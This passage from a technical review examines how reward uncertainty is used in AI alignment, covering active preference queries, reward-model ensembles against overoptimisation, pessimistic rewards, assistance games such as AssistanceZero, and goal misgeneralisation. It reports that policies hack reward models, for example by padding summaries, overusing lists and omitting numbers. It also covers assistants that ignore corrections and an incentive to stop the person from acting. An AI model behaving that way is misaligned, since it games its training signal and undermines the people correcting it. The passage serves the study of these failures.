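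Removing the uncertainty term made the results worse, so the bonus alone didn't produce the gain. Melo and colleagues also tried replacing epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty, which includes the randomness in people's choices, and the results were much worse. Labellers in such datasets typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so a rule based on total uncertainty can waste many answers on questions where people simply disagree. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a network can distinguish its own ignorance from disagreement among people well enough to be useful, and it comes from real human choices.

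### Tests from 2026

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble to decide whether to ask the labeller at all. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses and each member of the ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are scattered, the prompt goes to the labeller, which is again a reward model. If the members mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label itself. AERO also discards pairs that the members individually rate as too close to even, roughly those with p between 29% and 71%.

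With two language models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, AERO achieved higher win rates through most of training than training on random pairs did, using the same number of answers from the labeller. It had a smaller but consistent lead over the method from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, which also uses an ensemble. However, AERO's policy also trains on labels supplied by the ensemble, so it gets more training pairs per answer from the labeller. Its lead over random pairs therefore combines the effects of better questions and extra data.

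*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection over random selection. The researchers trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using other models as labellers. When the policy had 1.7 billion parameters and the labeller was a strong reward model, active and random selection both produced win rates of about 50% to 60% against the starting model. When GPT-5-mini was the labeller, active selection did worse than random.

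Active selection did seem to prevent occasional collapses in performance. In one harmlessness experiment, random selection reduced a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while active selection left it almost unchanged. But each round of active selection took about 20 times as long. That extra time is hard to justify when labels are cheap. Even in 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human answers would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

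The null result is limited evidence about reward uncertainty, because Oh and colleagues didn't test an ensemble or any other reward distribution. Their rule picks the prompts for which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. A request for a poem can have many plausible responses even when the agent has no uncertainty about what people like, and a large gap means that the model already rates one response much higher than the other.

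If selecting prompts by ensemble disagreement beats selecting them at random, the result is also hard to interpret, because the ensemble may disagree most on prompts that are simply difficult. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a protocol that adds a control group of prompts matched on initial reward scores but not selected for disagreement. The paper's pilot results include only the comparison with random selection.

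### Why the results differ

A selection rule can only help if some candidates are much more informative than others. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* had 100 responses to each prompt, and so 4,950 possible pairs, whereas Gleave and Irving picked each comparison from 16 existing ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's own responses are informative enough for a random sample to work well, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the responses in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* also came from a language model. A likelier reason for that paper's large gain is that the reward model had to find the best of 100 responses, and random pairs rarely include responses that good.

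A selection rule can only choose questions about behaviour that the policy produces. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so its rallies continued indefinitely.

Pretraining might also reduce the benefit, since Oh and colleagues argue that language models learn so much from it that careful selection adds little. For reward models, Melo and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. Their method reduced the number of answers needed on Reddit posts by 31% to 33%, even with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Selecting by information gain alone still failed at those sizes, so better features didn't stop it from choosing repetitive questions.

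Noise in the answers determines how many questions are wasted. The program that answered the questions in Christiano and colleagues' experiments made no mistakes, so if a reward model put p near 50% on a pair with different true rewards, the uncertainty always came from the model's ignorance. The simulated labeller in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* was noisy, but its noise followed the formula that the reward model assumed. People's mistakes need not follow any such formula, and some labellers know more than others. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method that accounts for both labellers' expertise and how informative each question is.

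### Ranking questions and deciding whether to ask

These experiments test whether uncertainty estimates rank questions usefully, but they mostly don't test whether the estimates are the right size. A rule that takes the highest-scoring pairs would select the same ones if every score were ten times too small. AERO comes closest to the decision a deferring agent faces, but it sets its threshold by splitting each batch into high- and low-disagreement groups, so shrinking all the disagreement scores by the same factor would send the same prompts to the labeller.

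Thompson sampling depends on the size of the uncertainty, because a wider distribution makes the draws differ more often. But developers can tune that size for the task. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* tried values of 0.1, 1 and 10 for a setting that controls how much the heads vary, and kept whichever worked best for each selection rule. The ensemble's joint predictions were much better than a single reward model's, so the ensemble's uncertainty was informative. Yet a setting tuned to produce good questions may not give the correct probability that an action will do harm.

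The difference matters when the agent can choose not to ask. Suppose three actions each have an expected value of 1, and the correct standard deviations are 2, 1.5 and 1. With a reliable human and the earlier penalty of 0.05 per consultation, the agent should ask about all three, because each standard deviation is above the threshold of about 0.85. If the agent instead reports a quarter of the correct values (0.5, 0.375 and 0.25), a training loop limited to one question would still pick the right action to ask about, but the deployed agent would carry out all three without asking.

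## Experiments in which a policy is optimised against an uncertain reward

Training a policy tests a reward model more severely than predicting people's choices on a fixed dataset does, because optimising for high scores tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Useful uncertainty estimates would be high on those responses.

Researchers study two kinds of search. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, each round of training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the policy can learn to write responses that the original language model would almost never have written. The only limit on this change is a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

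### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Most of these experiments use an ensemble of reward models and combine the members' scores into a single reward by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In this invented example, five members score three answers to the same question, and the variance is multiplied by 0.5 in the third method.

| Answer | Members' scores | True quality | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
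|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Off-topic | 6.0, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 1.0 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Padded | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2, 3.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

The average ranks the off-topic answer above the direct one because one member badly overrates the off-topic answer. The minimum and the variance penalty correct this. But the padded answer, which is the worst of the three, ranks first under every rule because all five members overrate it by about the same amount. How well an ensemble protects against overoptimisation therefore depends on whether the policy mostly finds errors that one member makes or errors that all members share.

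### Gains measured by a simulated judge

To detect overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of far more responses than people could judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the training comparisons, smaller "proxy" reward models are trained on those labels, and the policy is trained against the proxies. Overoptimisation has begun when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

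*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used this design to test ensembles. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies that differed only in random seed. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

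The experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. When the labels were noisy, optimising the ensemble's average reward still led to overoptimisation, but optimising its minimum reward or penalising its variance did not.

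In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues had to add a small drift penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it completely. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy was trained on their average score, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. This is direct evidence that an ensemble's uncertainty rises in at least some of the cases where a policy exploits the ensemble.

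However, the design favours ensembles in two ways. As in Gleave and Irving's oracle experiment, a bias the ensemble shares with the model that labels its data doesn't count as an error. The flipped labels are also random, whereas annotators can make the same mistake consistently.

### Errors that survive in an ensemble

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of an assistant's answers. For a third task, factual summaries of news articles, they trained the reward models on data about whether one text supports another. They also tried pretraining the underlying language models separately, which Gleave and Irving had proposed for reward models that are too alike.

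In one experiment, researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, but they often disagreed under optimisation. When two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones for more than half the prompts, both for summaries and for assistant answers.

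Separate pretraining helped. On Reddit summaries, a bigger reward model trained on the same data scored the responses that the largest reward models picked above ordinary responses at the following rates.

| What picked the response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Average of five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

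The conservative rules made little difference here. The plain average usually performed best or close to best, and the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles, where it appeared only at the smallest size.

That count probably understates the problem, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they used a different language model as the judge, one that had not been trained on those comparisons. This supports the worry about the gold-model design, in which the judge and the reward models are also closely related.

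They then looked for specific faults in the trained policies. On Reddit summaries, people slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied from the post. Training against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately doubled both the average length of the summaries and the length of the longest character sequence that a summary shared with the post. Training against each member alone also made summaries substantially longer, so the members had all learned the same exaggerated preference for length.

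The assistant began answering in lists more often. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. This case is less clear-cut, because the ensemble averaged its members' rewards and only three of the five members led to that many lists when used alone. A more conservative rule for combining the rewards might have prevented this. On the third task, every reward model favoured short summaries that left out numbers, since a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

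The preference data can explain why the ensemble members agree. Ensembles tend to disagree about inputs near the boundary between good and bad, and they underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. If longer summaries were slightly better everywhere in the data, each member may learn "longer is better" and apply it even to summaries twice as long as any in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that dropout and epistemic neural networks could fail in the same way, because neither measures distance from the training data.

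### Why more disagreement data would not help

Disagreement misses errors that all the members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, from August 2026, proves that no calculation using only the members' scores can reveal such an error. If all five members score the padded answer at about 4, its quality may be 4, or it may be 0.5 with every member overrating it by 3.5. To tell these cases apart, a system needs either information from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check of the answer or a person's opinion, or a strong assumption about how the errors arise.

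The paper also calculates how much damage a search can do. Let v be the variance of the error in the average score and K the number of candidates. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, then the expected overestimate of the chosen candidate, apart from any error that affects all responses to the prompt equally, is at most

√(2v · ln K)

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 1.52 for 100 candidates and 2.15 for 10,000. Searching a hundred times as many candidates raises the limit by only about 40%, which is reassuring for best-of-n sampling. But the result assumes the errors stay this well behaved as the search continues. A policy trained against the reward models can move to responses where they are much less accurate, and according to the paper, its guarantee doesn't cover that kind of training.

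The accompanying experiments are small. In one, a language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, and the researchers tested different ways of combining five reward models to choose among them. Only 3% of the answers were correct. Choosing by the average reward gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, while using the minimum or a variance penalty gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Over a third of the test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule failed on most of the problems where a correct answer was available.

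Using five reward models improved on using one by about 3 percentage points. In a separate test with two small generators, four reward models were only as useful as about 1.5 independent ones because the models' errors overlapped. The experiments are too limited to show which rule is best, but the proof about shared errors doesn't depend on them.

### How pessimistic the reward should be

The variance penalty needs a multiplier, and Coste and colleagues found that many values worked. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues tried to derive the right value, and in doing so showed that the three usual rules are versions of a single formula.

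Their derivation imagines an adversary who can change the probabilities in the reward distribution to make the average reward as low as possible. The adversary starts from p, the distribution the reward model supplies, and replaces it with Q. For moving away from p, the adversary pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary therefore minimises

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p)

The solution multiplies the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this back gives the effective reward, the single number on which the policy should train:

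r̃ = −β · ln E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The value r̃ approaches the average as β grows, because the adversary has less freedom, and approaches the minimum as β shrinks towards zero. If the distribution is normal, r̃ equals the average minus variance/(2β).

In the off-switch example, deleting the old folder is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so the average is 4 and the variance is 144.

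| β | Effective reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| 10 | −5.72 | −3.20 |
| 1 | −18.39 | −68.00 |

When β is 10, the adversary raises the probability that the folder is an only copy from 20% to 83%. The variance penalty is a good approximation when β is large, but when β is 1 it gives deletion a value of −68, which is below the worst possible outcome of −20. This happens because the penalty is based on a bell curve, while the folder has two possible values.

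Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the drift penalty in ordinary training, which removes the free multiplier. They acknowledge that the two quantities have different roles and need not be equal, and say they tie them together for simplicity. The choice matters because deleting the folder has a positive effective reward if β is above about 22 and a negative one if it is below. They report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that their value works better than a multiplier chosen by trial and error.

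The same paper derives a second formula, with the signs reversed, from a common way of treating reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. This formula gives uncertain options a bonus. With β at 10, deleting the folder has an effective reward of 7.89 instead of −5.72. Uncertainty about reward therefore doesn't make an agent cautious by itself, so designers have to add the caution.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

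Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, shrinks the value of uncertain actions instead of subtracting a penalty. The agent has five estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. It also receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It divides the average estimate μ by a number that grows with both kinds of disagreement:

score = μ / (1 + λ(a·σ_m + b·σ_h))

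Here σ_m is the standard deviation of the agent's estimates, σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings, λ controls the overall strength of the discount, and a and b weight the two terms.

The main tests took place in small grid worlds where some squares were traps that had a high observed reward but a bad true reward. In the largest grid, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm. Tests that removed parts of the method suggest that the discount was essential. In the smallest grid, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times, an agent that measured both kinds of uncertainty without acting on them visited it about 13.5 times, and an agent using the full method almost never visited it.

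This is weak evidence about learned uncertainty, because Singha programmed the annotators to disagree at the traps. One annotator gave those squares highly variable ratings, so the uncertainty signal marked the faulty rewards by design. When the agent had to rely on its own five estimates, it still visited the trap about four times. Avoiding the trap also didn't guarantee good performance on the task. In the smallest grid, the true return rose from −19.8 to only −4.0, although reaching the goal is worth +10. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the largest grid, where one table lists 10 trap visits for the method in the last 100 episodes and another lists 274.

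A more basic flaw in the formula is that uncertainty raises the score of a harmful action, because dividing a negative number by something larger than one moves it closer to zero. If emailing a private folder to the whole office has an average value of −8 and disagreement makes the divisor 4, its score is −2. The agent would then prefer it to a minor mistake whose value is known to be −3. The paper's proofs that the score behaves sensibly apply only to actions with positive values.

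### Does early caution backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. They use "conservative" to mean that a policy stays close to the language model it started as, not that it avoids responses whose reward is uncertain.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on fixed preference data, with a low, medium or high penalty for drifting. They then trained each version further on school maths problems, using the average score of three reward models, and compared that score with accuracy, the share of correct answers. Their measure of hacking adds up the periods in which the reward models' score was ahead of accuracy, with both taken relative to their starting values. It came to 31.1 for the low penalty, 43.0 for the medium and 145.8 for the high.

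There are good reasons not to rely on this result:

- The paper reports three settings and no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six.
- The penalty in the second stage also grew with the setting from the first, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution.
- The measure divides by the starting values, which makes it unstable if a starting value is close to zero. In the low-penalty run, the gap between the two curves reached about −3 million, but the total ignores negative gaps.
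- The proposed explanation is that a strong penalty makes the policy's responses less varied. The measured variety was almost the same in all three versions, and the paper's own proof implies that a stronger penalty increases it.

Disagreement between the reward models rose with the penalty, from 1.80 to 2.09. That would fit the idea that disagreement is a warning sign of hacking, but Sahoo and colleagues didn't use the disagreement to change the reward, and three runs are too few to establish a pattern. At most, the study is a reason to test whether a policy that starts close to its original model stays safe when training continues.

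### Caution in unfamiliar situations

The experiments so far test whether reward uncertainty prevents overoptimisation during training. *Learning to be Cautious*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, tests whether it can also produce sensible behaviour in situations the agent hasn't encountered. Designers often handle such situations with safety rules, such as a list of states to avoid, but they can't anticipate everything. The paper's agent has no such rules and instead works out which behaviour is cautious from its belief about the reward function, which is represented by an ensemble of neural networks.

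The method draws N reward functions from the belief and looks for a policy with the highest average reward across the k functions under which it scores worst. Suppose N is 4 and deleting a folder is worth 4, 4, 4 and 0 under the four functions, while compressing it is worth 2 under all of them. If k is 4, the agent averages over all four functions and deletes the folder, because deletion averages 3. If k is 1, the agent considers only the worst case, which is 0 for deletion, so it compresses the folder without having been told that compression is the safe option.

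The method evaluates a whole policy under each reward function, rather than taking the minimum score for each response separately. Each evaluation therefore uses the same function for every action, instead of one for the first action and a different one for the second. The resulting policies behaved cautiously in a series of tasks in which the cautious behaviour was progressively less obvious.

The result shows that an ensemble's belief about reward can be enough to make an agent cautious in a new setting, provided the members disagree there. If all of them had learned that deletion is worth 4, the agent would delete the folder whatever the value of k. The researchers also designed the tasks to test for caution, so success on them is little evidence of how often the members would disagree when a language-model agent encounters an unfamiliar command.

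### Avoiding an action and asking about it

A pessimistic reward gives each response a single number, so the trained policy has no record of where the reward models disagreed and no incentive to consult anyone. In the first table, the off-topic answer has a penalised score of 0.52, and training would treat it exactly like an answer that every reward model scored at 0.52.

The policies in the language-model experiments also had no way to hand a decision over to a human. They could write a question to the user, but the reward model would score it like any other text, based on how much annotators like such questions rather than on what the system could do with the answer.

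Pessimism itself doesn't discourage deference. Suppose an agent with β at 10 can ask the folder's owner, who knows what is in it and will block the deletion if it is an only copy. Asking reduces the possible loss from 20 to 0, so its effective reward is 7.05, compared with 0 for leaving the folder alone and −5.72 for deleting it. The pessimistic agent therefore gains 7.05 by asking, while an agent that uses the average gains 4. But a policy trained only on the effective reward of −5.72 can't calculate the benefit of asking, so it leaves the folder alone.

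Best-of-n sampling is a partial exception, because the reward models are still running when the system answers a user. A developer could make the system consult a person whenever the reward models disagree about the highest-scoring response. In the first table, this would catch the off-topic answer if it scored highest, but the padded answer would reach the user unchecked because the models agree about it almost perfectly.

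## Reinforcement-learning agents that act on a belief about the goal

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows, and the assistant has to infer it from her actions. The assistant still has a distribution over possible rewards when it acts, unlike a policy trained on a pessimistic reward.

### Assistance as a planning problem

Write θ for the person's goal. Both players receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, her action, the assistant's action and the goal. The assistant starts with a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible goal. When it sees her act, it applies Bayes' rule:

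new b(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · b(θ)

Here π_H, a model of the person, gives the probability that she would take action a_H in situation s if her goal were θ. Once a developer fixes this model, the assistant's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an ordinary planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden.

Suppose the agent from the off-switch example can watch the folder's owner for a day before deciding. It assigns a 60% probability to her opening the folder if it holds the only copy of something and 10% if it is junk, so overall there is a 20% chance that she opens it. If she does, the probability of an only copy rises from 20% to 60%, the expected value of deletion is −8, and the agent leaves the folder alone. If she doesn't, the probability falls to 10%, the expected value of deletion is 7, and the agent deletes the folder. Watching first is worth 0.8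 × 7 = 5.6, compared with 4 for deleting the folder at once. The agent has a reason to wait even though nobody gave it a rule about waiting and the owner never answered a question.

Planning takes a lot of computation because the planner has to consider every belief it might hold later. *The Oversight Game* cites a proof that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete even if the environment contains no randomness, so it is almost certainly impractical for large problems. Most experiments therefore used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer.

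### A building assistant with 10^400 possible goals

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to play a far larger assistance game, based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and the assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. They work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, counting air. There are over 10^400 possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions, although most actions are invalid at any moment. The blueprints come from houses that people built in Minecraft, and the researchers kept separate houses for testing.

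Both players get +1 for each change that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 for each change in the wrong direction. Doing nothing earns zero, which gives the assistant a fixed reference point that scores learned from comparisons usually lack. If the assistant assigns probability p to a block belonging in an empty position and 1 − p to the position staying empty, placing the block has an immediate expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The assistant should place the block if p is above one half, and otherwise wait and watch.

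Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. They tested it with a program that imitates people in place of a real person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
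| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The researchers attribute this to PPO having to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The reward also depends on what the person does, and a sensible guess about a block will sometimes be wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks usually lowers the reward, so the policy learns to do almost nothing. This inaction doesn't come from a useful belief about the goal, though it could look like caution to someone watching.

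Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduced the noise, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could also give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. The best PPO assistant was trained with this flawed reward and still built only 7% of the house.

### Predicting the goal before choosing an action

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the reward, but an assistant has to predict what the person will do next and how much reward an action will bring. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four output heads. Two are the same as AlphaZero's, one for suggesting actions and one for estimating future reward. The third gives a probability for each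 block type in each position of the finished house, and the fourth predicts the person's next action.

The assistant uses these outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations:

1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples an action for the person from the network's prediction.
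3. It adds both actions to the history and runs the network again, which gives an updated belief about the house.
4. It estimates the reward by averaging over that belief.

The simulation continues until it reaches a new point in the tree, where the network estimates the remaining reward. Because the belief changes during the simulation, the search can show that it's better to wait for the person's next move before placing a block.

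During training, the true blueprint is available as a label. The goal head's loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the correct house, and the action head learns to imitate the search's choices. The goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalised it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the share of the house built by the assistant fell from 25.2% to 18.1% in a smaller test, though the margins of error overlap. Without memory, the assistant was no help, as one would expect if it has to infer the goal from the person's past actions.

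Turning off the search after training made no difference, and the assistant still built 27.3% of the house using only the head that suggests actions. In such an assistant, uncertainty about the goal affects behaviour because the policy learned to respond to the history. The policy doesn't consult the goal head's probabilities when it acts. A developer could read those probabilities to see what the network predicts, but the policy's actions may not match them.

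Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how well calibrated the goal predictions are. The training loss encourages calibration because its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. But this applies only to the training houses, and the overfitting is a reason to doubt that the predictions are calibrated on other houses. If the assistant assigns a probability of 70% to blocks that belong only 40% of the time, it expects an average reward of +0.4 per block but gets −0.2.

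AssistanceZero's score is some indirect evidence on whether its predictions are well calibrated. An assistant's mistakes reduce its share of the house, which can be negative, as it was for one version of PPO (−14.4%). AssistanceZero's 27% therefore means that its changes were right more often than wrong, and it chose those changes itself, so they were not a random sample. But a predictor can be right more often than wrong and still be badly overconfident, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

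### The model of the person

The assistant can learn from the person's actions only if it has a good idea of why people act as they do. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person, using 18 recordings of five people building houses. The table gives the prediction error of four of these models on people building alone, measured as cross-entropy (lower is better).

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 20 minutes |
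|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained to build well | 12.23 | 100% |
| AlphaZero, trained to build well | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 91% |
| Real people | – | 95% |

Models that build almost perfectly are poor predictors of people, and the assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other models. This matters for the off-switch argument, which in its simplest form assumes a rational human. The researchers chose a simulated partner that combines imitation and search for the final assistant. With this partner, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to predict the person's next action, like a code-completion tool, built 2.3%. Further training on recordings of an expert human assistant raised this to 2.9%.

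Sixteen people then tested the assistant by building the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study is small, but it shows that a policy trained with a simulated person can help real people.

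### Corrections without an off switch

Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the others itself. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. The assistant had learned to treat a broken block as evidence about the blueprint and apply that evidence to the rest of the wall. The support for this comes from players' comments and illustrated examples, not a count of how often corrections worked.

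In this game, the assistant treats a correction only as evidence about the goal. Suppose it is 95% sure that a block belongs in a wall, and the person breaks the block. If the assistant's model implies that people break 20% of wrong blocks and accidentally break 2% of right ones, its confidence falls to 66%. Putting the block back still has a positive expected reward, whereas a deferring agent would leave the block out because the person removed it.

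The experiment didn't test deference to a shutdown command. The assistant could move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. It had no off switch to respect or disable, and the person couldn't veto an action before it happened. The assistant couldn't ask questions, so it could resolve its uncertainty only by watching.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying the same method to language models, with chat messages as actions, a hidden task description as the goal and another language model playing the user. They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions because its reward would depend on the whole conversation, but they didn't train one.

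### When a person cannot correct an uncertain robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how an uncertain robot can ignore a correction even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last one.

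The robot assumes, as most methods for inferring goals do, that she acts as if she were working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape will place her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wide shape, then after a block at the side it becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

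If b is 0.2, the result is one third, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have completed it. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get the wide shape, however rational the robot believes she is.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that the person considers how it will react when she chooses her block. It models her as interacting with a simpler robot that reasons as above but sometimes makes mistakes. Each correctly placed block is worth +1 and each incorrectly placed block −1. If b is 0.2 and the simpler robot picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value, her two options have the following expected values.

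| Goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Placing the block at the side is now better only if she wants the wide shape. A robot that expects her to reason this way and reliably choose the better option becomes certain of her goal after one move.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own signalling action and signalling does not reduce the reward. A game with 10^400 houses and about 20,000 actions can't meet the first condition, because it has too few actions to give each house its own. They check their results by calculation on the block example, without training a network or testing human participants.

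The remedy also depends heavily on how the robot models the person. In one model, she chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(β × value). When β is 5, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape to 71%. When β is 1, the block raises it to only 31%, and the robot builds the tall shape again.

A different problem arises if the person really does act as if she were alone. Suppose 80% of the people the robot meets want the tall shape, and half of those start with a block at the side. The new robot treats that block as a signal for the wide shape, so it builds the wrong shape for 40% of people. The original robot is wrong only for the 20% who want the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the new robot is more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is true here, since a person who understands the convention can get either shape,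 but people who don't know it get worse help on average.

### A goal that the agent never learned

Unlike the robot in the block example, which had the right goal among its hypotheses, a network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may not represent the right goal at all. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

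An agent that considered both goals possible would have a reason to ask which one was right as soon as it saw the coin in a new place. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a standard agent's own uncertainty could prompt it to ask for help. They trained an agent with PPO on the original game, then placed the coin at random and let the agent ask for help at any step. Whenever it asked, a second agent trained on the changed game chose its next action.

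Five rules triggered a request when the agent seemed unsure what to do, for example when its most probable action had a low probability. Agents using any of these rules reached the coin more often than an agent that never asked, and no rule was significantly better than the others. But asking equally often at random moments worked significantly better than any of them. The rules mostly triggered requests at the far right wall, after the agent had already passed the coin.

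This result concerns uncertainty about actions, which is a poor proxy for uncertainty about the goal. An agent certain that it should go right can still be uncertain which of two equally good jumps to make, and it can run past the coin with no uncertainty about its actions.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which makes the agent ask when an observation looks unlike those from training. With the screen image as input, it did only slightly better than the five rules. With the agent's internal features as input, it did about as well as asking at random, and its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

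To find out why, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the changed game to determine when the helper took over. The controller that received the screen as input handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's features did so 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't encode the coin. If so, no uncertainty estimate based on those features could detect that the coin had moved. Reward models with frozen features have the same limit.

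The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a controller's behaviour rather than a direct test of the features. The controller that used those features also did far better than asking at random, so the features contained enough information for useful requests. However, the controller needed training on the changed game to find that information.

### Keeping two goals open

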